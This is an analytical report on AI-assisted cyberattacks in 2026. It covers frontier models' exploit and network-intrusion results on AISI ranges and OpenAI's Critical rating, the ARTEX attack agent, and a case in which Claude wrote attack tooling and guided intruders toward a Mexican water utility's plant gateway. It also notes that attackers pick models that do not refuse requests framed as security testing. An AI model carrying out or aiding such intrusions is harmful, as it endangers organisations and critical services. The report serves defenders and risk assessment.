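The zero for Elite challenges also rests on very few attempts. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the set has only seven challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in 17. Overall, Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all the usual protections switched on.

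### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated any model Critical.

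A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to invent new ways of attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, when told only the general aim. OpenAI's plain-language explanation is close to the first condition but somewhat softer. It says Astra can find zero-days and build working exploits "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step.

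The main evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, so that opening a web file ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control, which took less than 12 hours according to Socket. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, it found two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

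This seems to contradict Irregular, which saw no success against fully hardened targets, but the two companies ran different tests. Irregular gave every model the same fixed starting point and budget, while specialists ran OpenAI's assessments and may have given the model better tools or more time. "Hardened" also has no agreed definition. In one of Irregular's successes, the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, was switched off, whereas OpenAI's browser attack got through the sandbox. Together, the results suggest that Astra can defeat some well-protected software under good conditions, but not dependably.

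OpenAI's phrase "critical systems" could also mislead, because the expert-led tests it describes were on a browser and an operating system, not a power station or a hospital. Power stations and hospitals run browsers and operating systems, so the finding is relevant to them, but it doesn't show that Astra can reach a pump there from the internet.

The rating also doesn't describe what a criminal with an ordinary account can do. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Determined attackers can try many times, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and can cut them off.

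### Flaws that an attacker can't reach

A flaw is of little use to an attacker who can't reach it, and TrustedSec argues that most discussion of AI and software flaws ignores this. To judge how serious a flaw is, TrustedSec asks whether an attacker can reach it and from where, whether it appears in a common configuration, whether the attack's other requirements are realistic, and whether the attack achieves anything more useful than a crash. Irregular similarly points out that when researchers find a flaw in the wild, the faulty code may never run in the version people install.

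wp2shell did badly on all of these questions, from a defender's point of view. It affected a standard installation, websites are open to everyone, and the attacker ended up in control. The other flaws that AI helped to find look less threatening once the attacker's starting position is taken into account.

| Flaw or chain | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| wp2shell | Nothing | Control of the website |
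| Criminals' two-factor bypass | A valid username and password | Entry without the second factor |
| Astra's database flaw | A network connection to the database server | Commands on that server |
| Astra's text-message flaw | An app on the phone that may read messages | Power to change or delete messages |
| Astra's browser chain | A person who opens a web file | Commands on that person's computer |
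| Astra's operating-system chain | An ordinary account on the machine | Full control of the machine |

Only wp2shell lets a stranger in from the internet without anyone's help. A well-run utility doesn't connect its database server to the internet, so an attacker would have to break in some other way before using the database flaw.

The objection is correct about each flaw on its own, but it is weaker when an attacker can combine a flaw with a stolen login. A stolen password doesn't open an account with MFA, and the two-factor bypass is useless without a password, but together they let the attacker in. Similarly, a $700 account bought from a broker could let an attacker exploit a flaw that is only reachable after login. An agent that finds flaws cheaply therefore makes stolen accounts more useful, and stolen accounts make such an agent more useful.

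Some software also has to accept connections from the internet to do its job, such as the remote-access gateway that lets a company's staff work from home. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, reports that espionage groups target such gateways and routers. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that protects laptops and servers, so an intruder may stay on one for more than a year.

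Exploiting a flaw doesn't always give an attacker access to the critical system. A water company's public website may run WordPress on a rented server with no connection to the treatment plant. An attacker who used wp2shell there could deface the site or steal its data, but couldn't reach the pumps. The same attack would do much more harm to a benefits office that takes applications through its website.

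### The race between exploitation and repair

Once a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Attackers can then use the flaw against any organisation that hasn't installed the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using, so organisations ought to fix these first.

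Organisations are getting slower at fixing these flaws. Help Net Security, citing Verizon's data on 13,000 organisations, reports that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. One reason is that they have more flaws to fix. According to SecurityWeek, the median organisation had 50% more of them than the year before.

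*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion of the underlying records. Qualys counts each affected machine as a separate instance of a flaw. Four weeks after a flaw joined CISA's list, 35% of its instances were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it was only 9 days, however, and had not changed. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days if most machines get the fix quickly and a few take much longer. Those few matter most because an attacker needs only one machine that is still unpatched.

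Abbasi concludes that defenders are working as hard as ever but now have more work than they can handle. The number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells automated patching, which Abbasi recommends, but the figures do fit the explanation.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant's mean time to exploit is the average number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figure as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the fix was released. Most flaws may still be fixed before anyone attacks them, because the average leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, and a few zero-days used secretly for months can lower it considerably. Rapid7 (2026),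 another security company, confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, twice as many as the year before but still a tiny fraction of all the flaws that researchers report.

AI caused little of this change. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The patching figures show how far defenders had fallen behind before agents could do this work well.

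wp2shell gives an idea of the pace since then. WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July 2026. Two other security teams worked out the full attack for themselves over the weekend. By Monday, when Kues published the details, criminals were already using the flaws, according to the security company Patchstack, which CyberInsider cites. An organisation that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have been exposed for about 40 of them. WordPress avoided much of the damage by forcing automatic updates onto affected sites, but many products have no such mechanism.

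An agent probably makes the biggest difference to the typical hacker in the gap between a fix's release and its installation. These hackers used to wait until somebody with more skill published or sold a working exploit, then ran it against a list of addresses. With a capable agent, they could try to build the exploit themselves within hours of the fix. States already do this kind of work in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a North Korean group, APT45, sending an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks a collection of exploits that large would be impractical to manage without AI.

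Installing fixes promptly doesn't protect against zero-days, because no fix exists yet. Until recently, mostly state teams and rich criminals had them. If a ten-hour AI run can sometimes produce one for the price of a meal, people with much less money will have them too. An organisation can still limit the damage by taking software off the internet if outsiders don't need it.

### Defenders can run the same search

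AI makes this search easier for defenders as well as attackers. Kues found wp2shell and reported it to WordPress, and Irregular and OpenAI are reporting Astra's zero-days to the software's makers. Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to look for flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them.

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the complete source code, including code outsiders never see, and can search it before releasing the product. It can also fix a suspicious piece of code without first building a working attack, a step that took about four of the ten hours in Kues's case. If two people search the same program with similar models, they will probably find some of the same flaws, so a maker that searches first removes some of what an attacker would have found. Three researchers share the credit for wp2shell, which suggests that such overlap happens, although one case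 is little evidence of how often.

But a defender has to find every usable flaw, while an attacker needs only one, and new versions bring new mistakes, as WordPress 6.9 did. Dealing with reported flaws also now takes longer than finding them. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes a backlog of vulnerability reports so large that some programmes that pay for them have closed, including the one run by cURL, a file-transfer tool built into much other software. A person still has to decide which reports are real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works.

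## From one compromised machine to administrator control

A software flaw or a stolen password usually gets an attacker onto one machine, such as a billing clerk's laptop or a web server, and it is seldom the one they want. To stop a service or copy a whole database, the attacker normally has to go on to take over an account with much broader permissions.

### What an intruder does after getting in

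Most sizeable organisations group their Windows computers into a domain, which has a shared directory of users and passwords. Servers called domain controllers hold the directory and check logins against it. An intruder who controls one of these servers can log in as almost anyone in the domain, so intruders usually target them.

The intruder begins by mapping the network to learn which machines exist, who administers them and what each account can access. Much of this information is visible from an ordinary employee's account, because staff need to find colleagues and printers. The intruder then searches the first machine for credentials, such as saved passwords, keys in configuration files and login secrets held in memory. A software flaw or a careless setting may also give the intruder higher privileges on that machine. Any credential that works elsewhere lets the intruder log in to another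 computer and search that one too, a process called lateral movement.

A criminal with ordinary tools can sometimes get from one compromised machine to administrator control in very few steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Akira Affiliate Crashes Ransomware After Attempting EDR Evasion* describes an August 2026 break-in by a partner of the Akira ransomware gang. The attacker sprayed passwords at a remote-access gateway that had no MFA, got in, and went on to the domain controller.

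Some intruders now use AI to map a network. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) summarises a case from June in which an intruder with stolen credentials ran a script, apparently written by a language model, that compiled a report listing a domain's users, computers and groups. Free tools have produced such lists for years, so the script probably saved the intruder little work.

### Why one internal password can undo a strong login

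In August 2026 CISA published the results of two break-ins by its red teams, testers who attack an organisation with its consent. The teams attacked a government-services organisation and a water utility at the same time, using similar methods. They took full control of both domains and reached both organisations' cloud systems, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

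At the government organisation, the testers found a web application whose built-in accounts still had their default passwords. They used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, which got them onto four workstations. A badly configured digital certificate service then let an ordinary user obtain a certificate in an administrator's name. The testers opened three sensitive business systems with credentials that the organisation had stored as readable text, including cloud keys set never to expire.

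Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the testers at the water utility found a password in plain text in a configuration file. It belonged to a service account with powerful rights over a domain controller, which let the testers impersonate users across the domain.

Suppose a company's 2,000 employees all log in with passkeys, but a file that any of them can read contains a password like that one. An intruder who infects any one employee's laptop can then read the password and use it to gain administrator control. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the password from the file or limit what the service account can do.

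Excessive permissions cause the same problem even when no password has been left exposed. Paganini notes that in both organisations, some cloud applications had permission to read every employee's email, and neither organisation restricted applications with the kind of access rules available for people. At the government organisation, the testers used this access to read the security team's messages and check whether anyone had noticed them.

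Two organisations are too few to show how common such mistakes are. CISA's testers are professionals, but a typical hacker could also have used the default passwords or the readable file. Breaking into a critical system can have consequences beyond stolen email. In an earlier assessment described by CISA (2024), a red team compromised a domain controller and an operator's dashboard for physical equipment.

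### The arithmetic of a long attack

A route through a network may have dozens of steps. If an attack has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a 32-step attack about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the attacker would complete it about 72% of the time.

That calculation assumes that one failure ends the attack. An attacker who can notice a failure and try again is much more likely to finish. With *r* independent tries at each step, the chance of getting past a step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ, and the chance of completing all 32 steps is that number raised to the power of 32.

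| Success per try | One try at each step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% | 42% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The ability to recover from failure matters a great deal when comparing AI agents with the typical hacker, because an attacker who fails one time in ten but gets three tries succeeds more often than one who fails one time in a hundred but gets a single try. The FortiGate attacker could not repair a failed exploit and usually moved on to another victim, which is close to having one try per victim.

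These attempts are seldom independent, as with repeated runs against one target. But a real network often has several routes to the same place, so an agent can abandon a step and try another route.

Retrying also risks detection if somebody is watching. If defenders notice each failed try with probability *d* and throw the intruder out, an attacker with unlimited tries gets past a step with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), where *p* is the chance of success per try. An attacker who succeeds 70% of the time per try will always finish eventually if nobody is watching. If defenders catch 5% of the failures, the chance of finishing 32 steps falls to 51%, and if they catch 20%, it falls to 7%. So a test without defenders can make a persistent agent look far more dangerous than it would be in a well-watched network.

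### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured long attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, and the full attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, through stages including reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this is a judgement rather than a timed result.

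Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be partly luck.

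Models get stuck at particular steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to get past each one 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10.

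Models got further with more computing. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far than the other two.

The range was an easy target in several ways. Its builders had planted the vulnerabilities, the agent started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and the agent wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. In the formula above, *d* was zero. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after somebody had gained access to them.

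### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range has three separate Windows directories, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Administrators have to work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automated protection software runs on the computers.

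Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its builders planted. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it over five months, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete path to the goal, and AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

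The models started on a machine with standard security-testing tools, a network connection and no credentials. AISI told them the goal, which was to obtain the password hash for the research domain's built-in administrator account, and gave no hints. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes that this hash is itself a reusable credential, whereas a hash is normally of little use to a thief who can't work out the password.

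| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

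Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can do this reliably on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak. How the models worked is more surprising than the score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. As the arithmetic shows, this kind of recovery from failure also improves the odds of completing an attack, and the FortiGate attacker showed almost none of it ten months earlier.

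The cost is low by criminal standards. If a model did as well on a real network, which is a large assumption, somebody who had bought an ordinary account from a broker for $700 could reach administrator control for another $168. The total of $868 is well under the $1,300 that brokers charge for an administrator's account.

### Limits of the test

An error in the range's router limits what the result can show about logins. AISI had intended the models to start outside the network and break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services and the domain controllers directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no passwords. The runs therefore show what an agent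 can do once it has been let into a network, not that it could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to correct the error and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to keep bypassing them throughout a run of about 15 hours.

Automated protection software ran on the network throughout, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI therefore learned little about whether the models could stay hidden.

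AISI disabled an important Windows protection called Credential Guard, along with the wider security feature it belongs to, because it worked badly on simulated machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. The goal of the exercise was to steal a login secret, so the protection might have blocked some of the routes or slowed them. The machines also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

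Other differences from a real company could have made the task harder or easier. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud login service, which most companies now rely on. It also has no real users, who make mistakes, and none of the old systems that remain in most real networks. The goal was narrow, since a thief would still have to find and copy the research. AISI ran the models without internet access or human guidance, and says that better supporting software, larger budgets or human help could all improve the results.

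Irregular, by contrast, found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, and Zero Energy ran without Credential Guard or the latest security fixes. Both findings can be true if Astra can get through a well-designed network with a few gaps.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his two main cautions, that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and that it gives no evidence a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the NCSC sees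 inside many real networks and considers Zero Energy more secure than a good number of them. CISA's findings at the two American organisations are consistent with his view.

Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advises them to take systems off the internet if outsiders don't need them, fix flaws within hours, protect administrators' accounts, and practise isolating and recovering compromised machines. He says none of this advice is new.

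### Speed and the chance of getting caught

Human criminals already move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. In the criminal break-ins it saw in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. It reports that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024. Many of them used AI in some way, so these figures don't show exactly how fast people are without it.

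GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours can't be compared directly with criminals' breakout times, because breakout time covers a single move, often with a password that already works, while the Astra runs covered a whole campaign against a hardened network. A fairer comparison would time Astra and human hackers on the same network, but AISI has published no human time for Zero Energy. An agent that took 15.4 hours and started at six in the evening would finish at around half past nine the next morning, doing most of its work outside office hours.

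The speed of real AI-assisted attacks varies a good deal. Ankura describes an attack in which a financially motivated criminal went from first access to broad control of a large cloud system in roughly 72 hours, without new malware or a zero-day. The FBI reports that some intruders using an agentic tool called ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

A well-run security team can be fast enough. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) reports that defenders at the water utility CISA attacked isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. All three times beat the average breakout, although none would have stopped a 27-second one. CISA's testers could continue only because a cooperating insider ran their program on another machine. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies,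 credits the utility's knowledge of its normal activity and its defenders' authority to act, rather than a larger budget.

The government organisation did not detect the intrusion. Thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity hid the real ones, and several security teams could not see each other's systems. Analysts looked at one genuine alert, but they couldn't work out who owned the server and marked the alert as a false positive.

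Whether an organisation resembles the first or the second probably matters more against an agent than against a careful person, because current agents are noisy, sending bursts of requests and trying many things that fail. Finding flaws and staying hidden also seem to be separate skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was far better at breaking into software. Haigh also expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though Diario TI notes that detection helps only if they react in time.

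Defenders can exploit an agent's thoroughness. A company can leave a false password in a file and set an alarm to go off if anyone uses it. An agent that tries every credential it finds will eventually set off the alarm. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's cybersecurity agency recommends such traps because current tools put speed before stealth. The traps will have to change as the tools do, according to a draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

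Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that a security alert may take seconds, while deciding to shut down a production system can take an hour. At a utility or hospital, the delay may be justified, since disconnecting the wrong server could interrupt the service just as an attacker would.

One answer is to have an AI agent defend the network. In an experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network while a second copy defended it. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48, and the attacker compromised no machines. The defence may not have been the reason, because the attacker also compromised nothing in a second run of more than four and a half hours, in which a different model defended the network poorly. That model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones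 under attack, and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker may have been too weak for that network, and Opus 4.6 is well behind the models of late 2026.

### ARTEX and the official warnings

Criminals can use agents that others have built. In July 2026, a developer calling themselves "Autumn-27" released ARTEX, a tool intended for authorised security testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It turns a goal written in plain language into commands that several agents carry out, and it queries whichever outside language model the user chooses. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after widespread abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that by early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet.

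The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says attackers have used it since at least August against targets including energy, health care and government. ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as supplier portals and old services. The FBI also says ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

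Roth explains that agents have put neglected systems in danger. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only automatic scanners that treated all networks alike. Agents make it practical to read an obscure organisation's custom software and forgotten web pages closely. The search argument predicts this, and the FBI's cases are some of the first evidence for it outside a laboratory.

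Two campaigns give a rough idea of how often such attacks succeed. In October, attackers who had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* separates attempts from successes and reports at least 162 confirmed compromises, or about 7%, although some reports say the attackers gained access to all of the organisations. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4%. Both percentages could be too low, because investigators may not have found every victim. The ConnectWise attackers also had the advantage of coming through a trusted supplier. Most targets still seem to have kept the attackers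 out, but with so many targets, the attackers didn't need a high success rate.

The FBI's claim about unskilled users has less support. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to a China-aligned group, and Vapor Panda is a professional espionage team. The case most likely to involve a gang of ordinary criminals is in South Korea, where police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, but nobody has published how skilled they were.

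CISA followed with an alert on 30 November. It has responded to numerous incidents involving agentic attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many. In CISA's view, the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but the attackers still use the same techniques and exploit the same flaws. On the same day, the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift. All 55 of its field offices will help organisations prepare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

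CISA describes attackers using familiar techniques at higher speed, but on Zero Energy, AISI saw models devise their own techniques. The most likely reason for the difference is that attackers mostly use weaker models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX systems it analysed, because they are capable, cheap and do not visibly refuse requests that users present as security testing. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and people who run such models on their own machines can remove the safeguards.

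## Industrial control systems and other critical services

An intruder with administrator control of a water company's office network can read its email and stop its billing, but different equipment controls the pumps. To affect the water, the intruder has to reach that equipment and know which command would do harm.

### How plant equipment handles commands

The computer that controls pumps, valves and motors is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged device that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off. A PLC at a water tower might check the level several times a second and start a pump whenever it drops below two metres. Operators supervise the process with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which gathers readings from many controllers and shows them on control-room screens.

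Many controllers carry out any correctly formatted command they receive. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that much equipment still uses, has no field in its basic messages for a password or signature, because its designers assumed that everyone on the network would be authorized. An attacker who can send messages to such a controller doesn't have to get past a login, so the login argument doesn't apply.

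Other controllers do have a password, but it is often the factory default, which anyone can look up in the manual, or one that a whole shift shares. Operators share passwords because someone who forgets one while a tank is overflowing can't wait for a reset. Locking an account after several wrong passwords could also keep operators out in an emergency, and an attacker could trigger the lockout on purpose. Plant equipment stays in service for decades, and owners can often install fixes only when the process stops for maintenance, so known flaws may remain unfixed for years.

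Separating the office network from the operational technology (OT) network helps defenders, at least where the operator has done it properly. The industrial process is also hard for an intruder to interpret. An intruder who reads a controller's memory may find the number 4,000 in a numbered slot with no label, which could be a tank level or a chlorine dose. Changing it without knowing what it controls might do nothing, trip a safety device or cause damage. Relief valves and mechanical limits also work whatever the software does, and staff can often turn a valve by hand.

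Crude disruption takes much less knowledge. For example, anyone can guess that meat will spoil if a refrigerator warms up. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) mentions that the fridges of several British meat suppliers heated up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use.

An agent can supply some of the missing knowledge, because language models have learned a good deal about industrial equipment from manuals and textbooks. Those sources don't show which numbered slot holds the chlorine dose at a particular plant. The agent's other strength is trial and error, which is harder to use on machinery. An attacker can search for software flaws on a private copy of a program but can't make a private copy of a waterworks. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*,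 control systems in a live plant are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack can stop operations. The stoppage would alert the staff, although an attacker who only wanted to stop the plant would have succeeded.

Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The article also reports that Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, found that several groups have begun to map control loops, the links between a sensor, a controller and the machine it adjusts. These groups are collecting knowledge of the industrial process that most intruders lack.

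### The intrusion at Monterrey

Dragos also investigated a case in which an AI model searched for a way into a plant's controls. In late February 2026 Gambit Security, another security company, recovered a large collection of an unknown attacker's files. The attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes its findings from more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

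Claude did most of the technical work, while the GPT models processed stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting credentials and moving between machines, and revised it whenever something failed. A second program, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. The techniques were all publicly known. Dragos says tools like these would normally take days or weeks to develop, but here they took hours.

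The attacker was inside the utility's office network by January 2026 and told Claude to survey it, without mentioning industrial systems. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between plant equipment and office software. It identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target because of its likely connection to critical infrastructure, and looked for a way through. Dragos says this happened within hours of first access to the network.

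The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of default passwords and passwords based on information about the victim. It then directed two rounds of automated guessing, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the controls.

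Dragos calls the attempt password spraying, but it targeted a single password on one page, so it was closer to ordinary guessing from a list. Its failure supports the login argument, since a person with the same lists would have done no better.

The events before the login support the search argument. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and a typical hacker might well have scrolled past the word "vNode" in a long list of servers. Dragos points out that far more criminals know how to attack office networks than industrial plants, so a model that recognises plant equipment could send many of them towards it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) also describes the case as showing a wider pool of possible attackers using old techniques.

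A human attacker still chose the victims and gave Claude its tasks, so the case falls somewhere between a human hacker with a chatbot and an agent working alone. Dragos also compares Claude's speed with what Dragos has generally seen in manual attacks, not with the speed of a person who surveyed the same network.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for OT networks, concludes that utilities need such monitoring because they can't rely on prevention alone. At Monterrey, however, a preventive measure, the password, stopped the attacker. The argument is more convincing as a prediction about future attacks. In January Claude tried to guess the password, but a model as good at finding software flaws as GPT-6 Astra could also have searched the gateway for a way around the login. In May 2026 Dragos reported that AI models provided no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but that may not be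 true of later models.

### Booz Allen's test plant

On 6 October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from tests on real industrial equipment. It had built an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to resemble a factory, with hundreds of office and plant devices in separate network zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two advanced models from leading providers, which it declined to name. The testers gave the models the network boundaries and some general direction, but no source code or engineering documents.

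The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrator rights, worked out its protective zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* explains that the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The 16 minutes therefore show how little time a defender has when the equipment barely checks who is sending commands, not that a model can get past a strong login quickly. Defenders would need to be about as quick as those at the water utility that CISA tested.

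The SCADA test is more informative about what AI adds. The model first altered the wrong version of the operators' display. When nothing changed on the screens, it checked which connections were active, found the version the control room was using, and took over that one.

The same model found that one SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway could have sent commands through those connections without knowing any passwords, even if each controller had required a long random one. A stolen session token lets an intruder bypass passwords in the same way. The model reported that it could also make the operators' screens show false readings, but Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that the model only inferred this. The test did not deceive a real operator about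 a running process.

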